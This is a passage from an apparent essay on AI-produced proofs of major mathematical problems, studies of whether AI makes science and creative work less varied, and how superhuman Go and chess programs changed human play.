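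Some answers also become outdated quickly. In August, while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude instead proved that more than two-thirds of the zeros are simple (not repeated) and have a real part of 1/2. By September the mathematician Youness Lamzouri had a new proof, cited in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026). The November proof then made the part about 1/2 obsolete, but the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle whether all the zeros are simple, so methods for that question remain useful.

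People might have found the answer without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. If Masullo's proof is correct, AI didn't bring the answer much sooner, and the AI proof's main contribution is a second way of reaching the answer.

### Exotic spheres

Topologists treat two spaces as the same if they can stretch and bend one into the other without tearing or gluing. A stricter standard also requires the change to be smooth, with no creases or corners. An exotic sphere is the same as an ordinary sphere by the first standard but not by the second. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) recounts that John Milnor found such spheres in seven dimensions in 1956. Michael Freedman showed in 1982 that every candidate in four dimensions meets the first standard, but nobody knew whether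 any failed the second. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model constructs infinitely many four-dimensional exotic spheres.

Topologists tell two spaces apart by calculating something that must come out the same for both if they are smoothly equivalent. Similarly, two numbers that leave different remainders when divided by 9 can't be equal, though numbers with the same remainder may still differ. The main paper uses Khovanov homology, a calculation from knot theory that Mikhail Khovanov devised in the 1990s. It gives different results for the new spaces and the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, so the new spaces must be exotic.

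IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* notes that the Lean proof takes a different route, based on counting solutions to equations of a kind physicists use. The proof establishes that exotic four-dimensional spheres exist, but does not cover every claim in the papers, such as that there are infinitely many. The Stanford mathematician Ciprian Manolescu said that the proof contains new ideas and partly builds on his own work, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026). The result also gives topologists actual exotic spheres to study.

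Alpöge had obtained similar results at Anthropic but decided not to publish them, so other topologists could not use the idea until OpenAI's release.

### Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Dan Kagan-Kans, 2026) explains that the "pure" version describes only the particles that carry the strong force. Physicists use approximations to make extremely accurate predictions with such theories, but nobody had shown that an exact quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved it does. The Millennium Prize problem still requires a proof of the "mass gap", which means showing that the theory predicts no massless particles.

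Five outside experts reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists and accepted it in November. They checked whether the Lean code matched the problem, but "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, they said, as quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), also criticizes the proof for not properly crediting the human work it builds on.

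Tadeusz Balaban did the most important part of that work in the 1980s. Roughly speaking, his approach was to replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, and then keep the calculations under control as the grid became finer. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that he saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

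If Witten is right, the machine mostly supplied labour. That still enriches mathematics, because people have presumably abandoned many other good programmes when the work became too much for them. Witten called the proof a very important milestone, though he doubted it would change how physicists work.

The mathematical physicist Peter Woit is less impressed. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he writes that the material contains few of the new ideas the subject needs, and that it is untrue that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. "Half" may well be an overstatement, since Witten thinks the mass gap is pretty far off and that nothing like Balaban's work exists to help with it. But Woit sets a high bar. The official description of the problem, in a passage he quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), says that constructing the theory even in a finite space would be a major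 breakthrough, and a proof can do that while mostly using ideas from the 1980s.

### A lost fact

Claude's most useful discovery of the autumn may have been one with no new mathematics. Many secure websites and devices rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, in which everyone who follows a standard uses the same curves. Several of the US standard curves come from "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected the agency had picked seeds that led to curves it could break.

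An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds for the ECDSA curves came from a joke phrase, so people searched for the phrase. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that an internal Claude model had found the real source in under half an hour. It was an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, which makes a deliberate backdoor much less likely. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

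Somebody at the agency presumably knew all this in the 1990s, so this was a rediscovery. It gave people no new concept, and its method probably has few other uses. But it matters to far more people than the existence of Yang–Mills theory does, because it gives them more reason to trust the codes that protect their messages.

### Proof and understanding

The topologist William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), argued that mathematicians' real product is human understanding of mathematics. He thought people objected to the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem less because they doubted it than because they wanted a proof they could understand.

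Thurston had learned this partly from his own success. Early in his career he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He concluded that he had given people theorems when they wanted ways of thinking. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining the background, and many more people joined in.

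Tao similarly calls solving problems a proxy for the primary goal of developing understanding, and AI's recent results do less well by that standard. Alpöge and Buckmaster described an early AI-written draft of their work on fluids as the worst write-up in the history of mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the argument in its paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Having two proofs would be good for mathematics, but the mismatch makes the paper a poor guide to the code. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann result, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was.

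Defenders of AI proofs can reply that understanding may come later, because a proof contains reasons that people can work out. Five days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000, and produced a more readable version of about 300,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out that software can check after each cut that the proof still works. Rubinstein's explanation, which he wrote with help from several AI models, had reached 265 pages by then, though it still lacked readable proofs of some steps.

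This is a good reply for the Riemann hypothesis, but it depends on somebody working out the ideas behind a result. Mathematicians will spend years doing that for the most famous problem in their field. They may not do it for each of the hundreds of lesser results that AI has produced since September, though AI might do much of the explaining as well.

Studying a finished proof also can't reveal what its author left out. Tao complains, in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, that AI companies rarely disclose the approaches that failed, even though these often lead to later breakthroughs. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that its agents sent one another 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) while solving the problem. Most of what the 166-page paper leaves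 out was probably worthless, but a specialist might learn a lot from a list of the fifty best ideas that didn't work.

### From single results to whole fields

A few spectacular proofs are little evidence of what happens when thousands of ordinary scientists use AI. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues studied this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026). They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers described research that had used AI. Checked against experts' labels, the model scored 0.875, where 1 would mean that it found every such paper and flagged no others.

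Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But the papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. The researchers represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then compared how widely samples of papers spread out. They also found 22% less engagement among scientists, measured by how often papers building on the same AI work cited one another. They suggest that AI draws people towards established problems with plenty of data.

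The figures for individual scientists almost certainly exaggerate what AI does for them. Ambitious scientists with large teams and good funding are probably more likely to adopt new tools, and they would have published more anyway. Statistical adjustments can account for some of these differences, but not for those nobody recorded. Nobody randomly assigned scientists to use AI, so the study can't show how many more papers a typical scientist would publish by starting to use it.

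Science as a whole can stay just as broad even when AI-assisted papers cover a narrower range of topics. Suppose scientists write 100 papers spread over 50 topics, and AI then helps them write 200 more, all on 10 of those topics. The AI-assisted papers are much narrower than the others, but science still covers 50 topics. It loses something only if scientists neglect the other 40 to work on the popular 10. That may well be happening, since scientists have limited time and those who use AI receive more citations, but comparing AI-assisted papers with other papers doesn't establish it.

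Much of the research in the study also used older AI, such as programs that classify images or find patterns in large datasets. These programs need a lot of data, which helps explain why they pull scientists towards subjects that have it. The systems that constructed exotic spheres didn't need a large dataset of exotic spheres. It is therefore uncertain whether newer AI will have the same narrowing effect. The preference for well-known problems might survive for other reasons, since AI companies, for instance, have had a strong incentive to work on problems that were already famous.

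### Tasks with a way to check the answer

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. For example, mathematicians can reliably check a proof of a given theorem, but they have no comparable way to check a decision about which theorem is worth proving.

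There is a good reason to expect such a gap. Suppose a machine has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt. If it makes 5,000 attempts and software picks out any correct one, its chance of success is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%.

If a model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, making many attempts helps only when there is a reliable way to check which ones succeeded. Developers can also use such a check to reward the model during training, which makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Neither approach works nearly as well for explaining a proof or inventing a worthwhile field of study.

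The autumn's results mostly fit this picture. Lean could check the great proofs, and anyone who had the right generator could compare its output with the elliptic-curve seeds. The complaints concern things that Lean can't check, such as clarity, credit to earlier authors and whether the ideas are interesting. People had also posed nearly all the problems in advance, some more than a century ago. The August result about the zeta function is a partial exception, since Claude had set out to prove something else and offered to write up what it found.

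But these cases are weak evidence that the gap is growing. Companies chose problems where success would be obvious, and there is no comparable list of open-ended problems for measuring progress. If AI had become much better at suggesting research directions, people might not know for years.

The cases also suggest that the boundary is less clear than the word "chasm" implies. Lean can confirm that a finished proof is correct, but it can't assess whether an unfinished approach is promising. To find the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's agents had to try different approaches and decide which to pursue, though the researchers helped by using another AI to collect the most useful insights and pass them between groups. Applying number theory to plane geometry was also a creative step that no checker suggested. A machine can evidently learn some kinds of taste by working on problems whose solutions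 are clearly right or wrong.

None of the specialists quoted on these proofs has yet pointed to a major concept that AI invented and other mathematicians have adopted. This is unsurprising, because most of the proofs are less than three months old. Évariste Galois introduced the modern idea of a group around 1830, but his main papers did not appear in print until 1846, and mathematicians took decades more to make groups a standard part of their subject.

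## Whether AI makes culture more varied or more alike

Mathematicians need only one correct proof of a theorem, so it hardly matters if every AI system would have found the same one. But a thousand novels that tell the same story, however well, add much less to a culture than a thousand that tell different stories.

AI can also improve individual works while making the whole collection less varied. Suppose a hundred students write essays on *Hamlet*, and an AI model raises their average mark from 60 to 70 by suggesting the same clever argument to eighty of them. Someone who reads one essay will probably read a better one than before, but the teacher who reads all hundred may well learn less about the play.

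Sameness might matter most for the best works, since people forget most of the rest. If the quality of a thousand novels followed a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, the best would typically score about 99, or 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If AI raised the mean to 60 but cut the standard deviation to 8, the best would score only about 86. The average novel would be better, but there would be no novel as good as the one people might otherwise still have been reading a century later.

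### Better stories that resemble one another

Much of the worry about sameness goes back to an experiment in Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people, in three randomly assigned groups, to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked without AI, one could request a single three-sentence story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and one could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

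Access to one AI-generated idea raised stories' ratings for novelty by 5.4% and for usefulness by 3.7%. Access to five ideas raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%. Usefulness meant roughly how suitable a story was for its audience and for publication. The gains went mainly to writers who had done badly on a separate creativity test, and AI made little difference for those who had done best.

Doshi and Hauser measured how alike the stories were using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They scored each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases were about 11% and 9% of that range.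 Writers with access to AI also stayed about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than other writers did, which suggests that they anchored on what they had read.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by asking AI for an idea, but if everyone asks, readers get a narrower range of stories.

The experiment assigned access to AI at random, so it is good evidence that AI ideas can make stories more alike. It is weaker evidence that culture as a whole will narrow, because it compared similar numbers of stories with and without AI. In real life, AI also lets people write more stories, and a larger collection can contain more kinds even if its stories are more alike on average. There was also no sign that AI prevents masterpieces, since the most creative writers did about as well with it as without it.

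*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev that found the same pattern, with essays by people adding two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as essays by GPT-4. But those studies compared people with an AI working alone, and people can use AI in other ways. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the story experiment, but had the model generate 300 plots while playing ten different characters, instead of giving it the same instructions every time. The researchers concluded that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same AI in the same way, and that designers can avoid it.

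Nobody yet knows how far these results generalize. According to *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), earlier studies tested only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users, so they mainly show that AI can reduce variety and provide little evidence about which designs would preserve it.

### Ten unrelated words

Doshi and Hauser sorted their writers using the Divergent Association Task, in which people list ten words that are as different from one another as possible. The score is the average distance between the words' embeddings, multiplied by 100. "Cat, justice, volcano" would score much higher than "cat, dog, hamster".

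*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 100,000 people on this test. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the top half of the people had a higher average score than any model. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers picked the top half by their scores on the same test. The models are also old by now, as none came out after June 2025.

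When GPT-4-turbo took the test many times, it included the word "ocean" in more than 90% of its answers. The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of their answers. Each of GPT-4-turbo's lists might look imaginative by itself, but anyone who read a hundred of them would find them repetitive.

Newer models do the same with different words. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues gave the test to 55 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest and included "quasar" in 39 of 40 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40 of its answers. The researchers found no evidence that skill at joining distant things in one answer predicts skill at producing different answers each time.

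They also showed that a high score doesn't require creativity. A simple program that picks words by looking up the distances between them scored 94.1, compared with an average of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for AI models. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) similarly found that two methods with no creative ability outscored the AI models it tested. When the words also had to fit a given topic, smaller models often did best, while more advanced ones chose more fitting but less novel words.

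*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 67 sets of written tasks, from jokes and metaphors to scientific ideas. On five tasks that people also attempted, the best person beat the best model. The human group had only 201 members, and AI companies have since released stronger models, so this human lead won't last long, if it still exists.

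Beaty and colleagues also found that creativity in one area predicts creativity in the others very well for models, and much less well for people. The best comic writers and the best designers of experiments are mostly different people with different habits of thought. If the same two or three models led in every field, comedy and science would both depend on those models' habits.

### The Artificial Hivemind

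The most prominent claim that AI models all give the same answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 real chatbot requests that have no single right answer, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They compared the embeddings of the answers on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

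A model's answers to the same request were very alike. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity was above 0.8. Answers from different companies' models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI described a range of iPhone cases using some of the same phrases. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Alibaba models both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

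In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They concluded that a user who consults several models for variety may not get much of it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as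 a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the apparent sameness comes from the answers being about the same thing.

Answers to the same request were still two to three times as likely to be very close as they would have been if each had contained a different idea. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8. Among different-idea pairs, the figure was 20% or 32%, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different.

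Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 15 newer models, and had an AI model list what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors. There were also many rarer images, including glaciers, candles and calligraphers. They conclude that one image was dominant and many others were much less common, and that the two clusters came from reducing complicated data to two dimensions.

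They are right about the shape of the distribution, but their own figures make the answers look less varied than two clusters would. The effective number of images was 6.23 when they counted everything, but much of the long tail came from 132 answers that offered several metaphors for the user to choose from. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, 85.1% chose the river, and the effective number fell to 1.86, below the 2 that two equally popular images would give. In Jiang and colleagues' own data, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers.

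It is unclear whether people would do any better. Philosophers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and time was among the topics with the least varied answers of the twelve that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They began collecting metaphors from people online for comparison but stopped because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

The two groups also disagree about remedies. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Jiang and colleagues as saying that the solution must come from how developers train models. In reply, Schaeffer's group tested five rewordings of the request on all twelve topics, and each usually increased the measured variety. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery worked best, roughly tripling the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings varied. The most common idea's share of the answers fell from 48% to about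 35%, excluding answers that the labelling model couldn't classify.

Those unclassifiable answers are a problem because their share roughly doubled, from 20% to around 40%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Prompting clearly makes models' language more varied. It may also give people more ideas, but this experiment doesn't establish that. Nobody checked whether the startling metaphors were good.

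The dispute is narrower than it first appears. Another version of Jiang and colleagues' paper says that the unrelated pairs are only a guide to the scale and not a proper baseline, and describes better training as one part of a solution alongside better ways of using models. Both groups accept that models favour the river, but neither had a set of people's answers to the same requests.

### People's answers in thirteen languages

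*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 390 requests in 13 languages. The requests came from a multilingual collection of questions and answers written by volunteers, and most had answers from at least three people. Each model answered each request 50 times.

| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
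|---|---|
| Same model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Davey and colleagues argue that comparing one model with many people is reasonable, because most people hear from many other people but keep consulting the same AI. Comparing different models with different people is a fairer test of whether AIs give similar answers, and it points to the same conclusion. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. The eight exceptions all involved very small models whose answers in languages other than English were partly gibberish.

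Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages. In Basque, the people's answers were more alike.

This is the best evidence so far that models are more alike than people, and it answers the main complaint against Jiang and colleagues. But the models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, and longer answers have more room for the standard points that every answer makes, so length may explain some of the similarity. Davey and colleagues checked this for answers from the same model by cutting every text to 500 characters, and the difference barely changed. They did not repeat the check for answers from different models.

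The study's measures also can't separate ideas from style. Developers train chatbots to write in a similar helpful style, while volunteers write however they like, so part of the difference between 0.750 and 0.657 may come from tone and layout, which matter less to a culture than the ideas in the answers. The study included none of the leading commercial models.

The sameness is real, but how much more alike the ideas themselves are is unknown. Even less is known about the effect outside the laboratory. None of these studies measured whether a whole country's writing has become less varied, and a reader whose chatbot compares time to a river still hears other comparisons from friends, novels and songs.

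### Why models repeat themselves

One likely cause is that developers train their models on much the same text, including text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues suggest this explains the overlap between American and Chinese models, but they couldn't test it because companies keep their training details secret.

Another likely cause is the stage of training that teaches a model to be a helpful assistant. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after this stage on the test of ten unrelated words. The average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, so each answer became slightly more imaginative. But the number of different words a model used across 40 answers fell from 296 to 97, out of a possible 400. Doshi and Hauser found the same exchange of variety for quality in people's stories, but here it occurred in the models' own answers.

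Human taste may explain part of this loss. In the later stages of training, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argue that the people who do this tend to prefer familiar text, as psychologists would expect, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose a model originally gives an answer with probability p, and that raters favour familiar answers with strength α. Training rewards the model for high ratings but also penalizes it for drifting from its original behaviour, with strength β. Among answers that are equally good, the new probabilities are then proportional to

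p^(1 + α/β).

For example, suppose a model compares time to a river in 50% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 20%, and that α is twice β. The exponent is then 3, and the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. The effective number of images falls from 2.8 to 1.9, although nobody thinks the river is a better metaphor. The raters acted reasonably, since they only had to say which of two answers was nicer.

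Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a model for several answers, along with how likely each one is, instead of just one. A model that always tells the same joke when asked for one will often list different jokes when asked for several.

This points to a simpler cause that has little to do with training. Models usually start each conversation afresh. A person who had already offered the same river metaphor to a thousand strangers would be tired of it, but a model has no record of having used it. Each user gets an answer that would be good if nobody else had asked.

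### Sameness and capability

The evidence so far mostly suggests that models become more repetitive as they become more capable. If they became less repetitive instead, the problem might disappear well before anyone built a superintelligence. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a test that asked for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

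Patel and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. They had one answer per request from each model and no human baseline. They also treated each model's whole list of uses as a single text, so some of the decline could come from companies adopting the same list format. But they found a decline in all 1,000 random selections of models they tried.

Comparisons between models also suggest that more able ones tend to give less varied answers. Across the models that Schapiro and colleagues examined, scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning had a correlation of −0.59 with the variety of answers to Jiang and colleagues' requests, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. On another measure of variety, the correlation was −0.32. Davey and colleagues found that the better a model could translate into a language, the more its answers in that language resembled one another compared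 with people's. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated one of the original measurements with newer models, the average similarity of answers from the same model was 0.805, so the problem persisted.

Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models chose words further apart in meaning, though each increase in size helped less than the last. This doesn't show that larger models vary more from one answer to the next, because the study measured the distance between words within a single answer. A model can choose ten unrelated words and then choose the same ten when asked again, as GPT-5.4 nearly did.

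None of this shows that intelligence itself makes a mind repetitive, because the more capable models have also usually had more training as assistants, which is a likely cause of the repetition. Some of the variety in weak models' answers comes from mistakes and isn't worth keeping. Good answers to some requests should also be similar, as when two doctors who both know the right treatment recommend the same one.

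Models seem able to produce more variety than they normally do, at least in metaphors, which have no right answer to converge on. Beaty and colleagues found that telling 18 models to be creative, and not just effective, raised their scores for novelty and diversity by 1.4 standard deviations. Switching on reasoning mode, which lets models think before answering, raised the scores of another group of models by only 0.34. A superintelligence could presumably vary its work easily if somebody asked it to, but most people just type their question and take the first answer.

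### Building on one another

Cultural variety also matters because people make new things by combining old ones. In Weitzman's model, new ideas come from pairing existing ones, so a hundred versions of one idea would offer hardly any pairs worth trying.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, compares large models to writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use knowledge that others have gathered. It argues that picturing the models mainly as intelligent agents is a mistake. A market price, for example, summarizes what millions of buyers and sellers know, though it leaves out nearly all the detail. A language model similarly summarizes an enormous amount of what people have written.

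This view no longer fully describes what AI can do, since AI, unlike a printing press, has constructed an exotic sphere. But it still helps us think about variety, because it draws attention to what people pass on to one another. Printing made every copy of a book identical, yet it also let far more people read, disagree and write their own books. The sameness of a model's answers might therefore matter less than whether people use them as starting points or as final versions.

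In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested how the connections between people affect what a group can invent. Participants played a computer game in which they combined ingredients to make remedies. The most powerful remedies required combining products from two separate lines of development. In some groups, everyone could see what everyone else had made. Others were divided into subgroups that had only occasional contact.

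The fully connected groups did worse. Players sensibly copied whoever was doing best, so as soon as one line pulled ahead, everybody joined it and abandoned the other. In the partly separated groups, some players developed one line while others developed the other, so they had different discoveries to exchange when they met. These groups produced complex remedies that none of the fully connected groups made.

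Derex and Boyd designed the game so that success required two lines, but real inventions don't always require more than one. If one line alone had led to the best remedy, the fully connected groups would probably have found it sooner. Still, many real inventions do combine separate traditions, as when OpenAI's model applied algebraic number theory to plane geometry. That connection would not have been possible if all mathematicians had dropped number theory for geometry a century earlier.

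A popular AI adviser could make a partly separated society more like a fully connected one. Two songwriters who have never heard of each other may now get the same suggestion. The narrower range of topics in AI-assisted science papers may be an early example of this.

A culture needs variety to grow, but its members, whether people or machines, also need to pay attention to what the others have made. In *TerraLingua*, the AI agents with abundant resources produced plenty of novelty but seldom built on it.

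### One mind or many

A civilization with one superintelligence might resemble an extreme case of a fully connected group, since everyone would learn from the same source, and this could make their ideas more alike. The figures from Davey and colleagues support this worry for systems like today's. Asking the same model again gave the least variety, asking a different model gave more, and asking a different person gave the most, which suggests that a billion copies of one model would produce less variety than a billion people.

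But a single mind, unlike a crowd, can keep track of what it has already done. Suppose a hundred writers each choose one of a hundred equally good plots at random, without consulting one another. On average they will cover only about 63 of the plots, because many will choose the same ones. A superintelligence that remembered all its conversations could give each writer a different plot and cover all hundred.

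A superintelligence could also copy the arrangement that worked in Derex and Boyd's game. The players lost the weaker line because each chose separately, and anyone who stayed with it would have fallen behind. A superintelligence could keep part of its effort on the weaker line for as long as that line seemed promising. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a small scale when they worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in separate groups.

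Whether this would be enough depends on how much the parts of one mind can differ. A superintelligence can distribute a hundred plots only if it has thought of a hundred plots. People come up with different plots partly because they have led different lives, in different places and languages. Copies of one mind might share blind spots that none of them could notice. A superintelligence might overcome this by giving its copies very different training and experience, but it would then be much like many minds.

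The company running a superintelligence would also have to want variety. A user who asks for a story idea wants the best one, and she gains nothing if her neighbour gets a different one. This is the social dilemma Doshi and Hauser described, and here the company could solve it by giving users different ideas. Users would probably lose little, since the hundredth-best plot may be almost as good as the best. But a company that judged its model by asking users to choose between pairs of answers would never see the benefit of variety, because no single user can tell how varied everyone else's answers are.

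There is some evidence that people and AI together produce more varied work than either does alone. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared networks of people, networks of AI and mixed networks as they produced stories over repeated rounds. The AI-only networks began with the most varied stories but slowly lost variety. The mixed networks began about as varied as the human ones, gained the most variety and ended with the most varied stories. The experiment used a GPT model that is now well out of date and lasted a limited number of rounds, so it is weak evidence about a superintelligence. But it suggests that people could be worth having in a creative network even when they are not its best writers, because they keep adding ideas that the AI would not have produced.

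## What superhuman programs did to human Go and chess

Experiments with mixed networks of people and AI last only a few rounds, but chess and Go players have had superhuman machines for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. People have recorded the moves of important games for centuries, so researchers can compare human play before and after the machines arrived.

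The machines are now far ahead. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts the rating of the chess program Stockfish at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the highest that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest player in history, has reached. Under the Elo rating system, a player who is d points ahead should score on average

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. For d = 800 this is 0.99, so Carlsen could expect about one point from a hundred games. The figure is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

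### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. On move 37 of its second game against Lee, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's on the fourth. Players had long thought that pressing from the fifth line gave the opponent too much safe territory along the edge. Dean recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play the move. DeepMind's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He lost the game, and later the match by four games to one.

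Move 37 impressed experts because it was unlikely and also worked, so it met Boden's conditions for creativity of being new, surprising and valuable. Being unlikely wouldn't have been enough, since a board with 300 empty points may offer hundreds of moves that experts would almost never choose, nearly all of them because they are bad. Dean basically agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo a very simple program, but that doesn't make the move less creative, because simple rules can have consequences that nobody foresees.

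One brilliant move adds little to Go unless other players can use the idea behind it. The early 3-3 invasion, in which a player takes the point three lines from both edges of a corner, is a better example of a reusable idea. It secures the corner at once, but players avoided it in the opening because the textbook continuation gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. DeepMind explains that AlphaGo left out some of the textbook exchanges, and so gained the corner while giving the opponent less influence. Human players soon began to copy it. In May 2017 Ke Jie, then the strongest human player, played a 3-3 move against AlphaGo on the seventh turn. *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (The World of Chinese, 2017) reports that viewers gasped, because AlphaGo was the only player known to risk it so early.

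### Better moves and newer ones

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They rated each move with KataGo, a free program much stronger than any person:

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

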